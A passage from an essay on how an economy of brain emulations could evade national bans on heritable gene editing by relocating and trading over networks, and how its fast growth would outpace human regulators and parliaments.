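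A clan of emulated accountants could also move to a country that allowed the edits and sell its work to every other country over a network. A couple who want an edited baby, by contrast, have to travel for each child. National rules have held back heritable editing while few people had a reason to evade them. Such rules would be much less effective if one country's whole economy grew faster because it had no ban.

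Gene editing developed slowly enough for governments to respond to He Jiankui. No second case came to light while China rewrote its criminal code and Japan replaced guidelines with a law that carries prison sentences. An emulation economy that doubled every month would be four times as large by the end of the 60 days that Japanese researchers must wait for the government to review their plans, and about 4,000 times as large after a year. Regulators who were themselves emulations could keep up, because at a thousand times human speed they could do 60 days of work in under an hour and a half. But a human parliament would still need weeks to debate and vote on overruling them.
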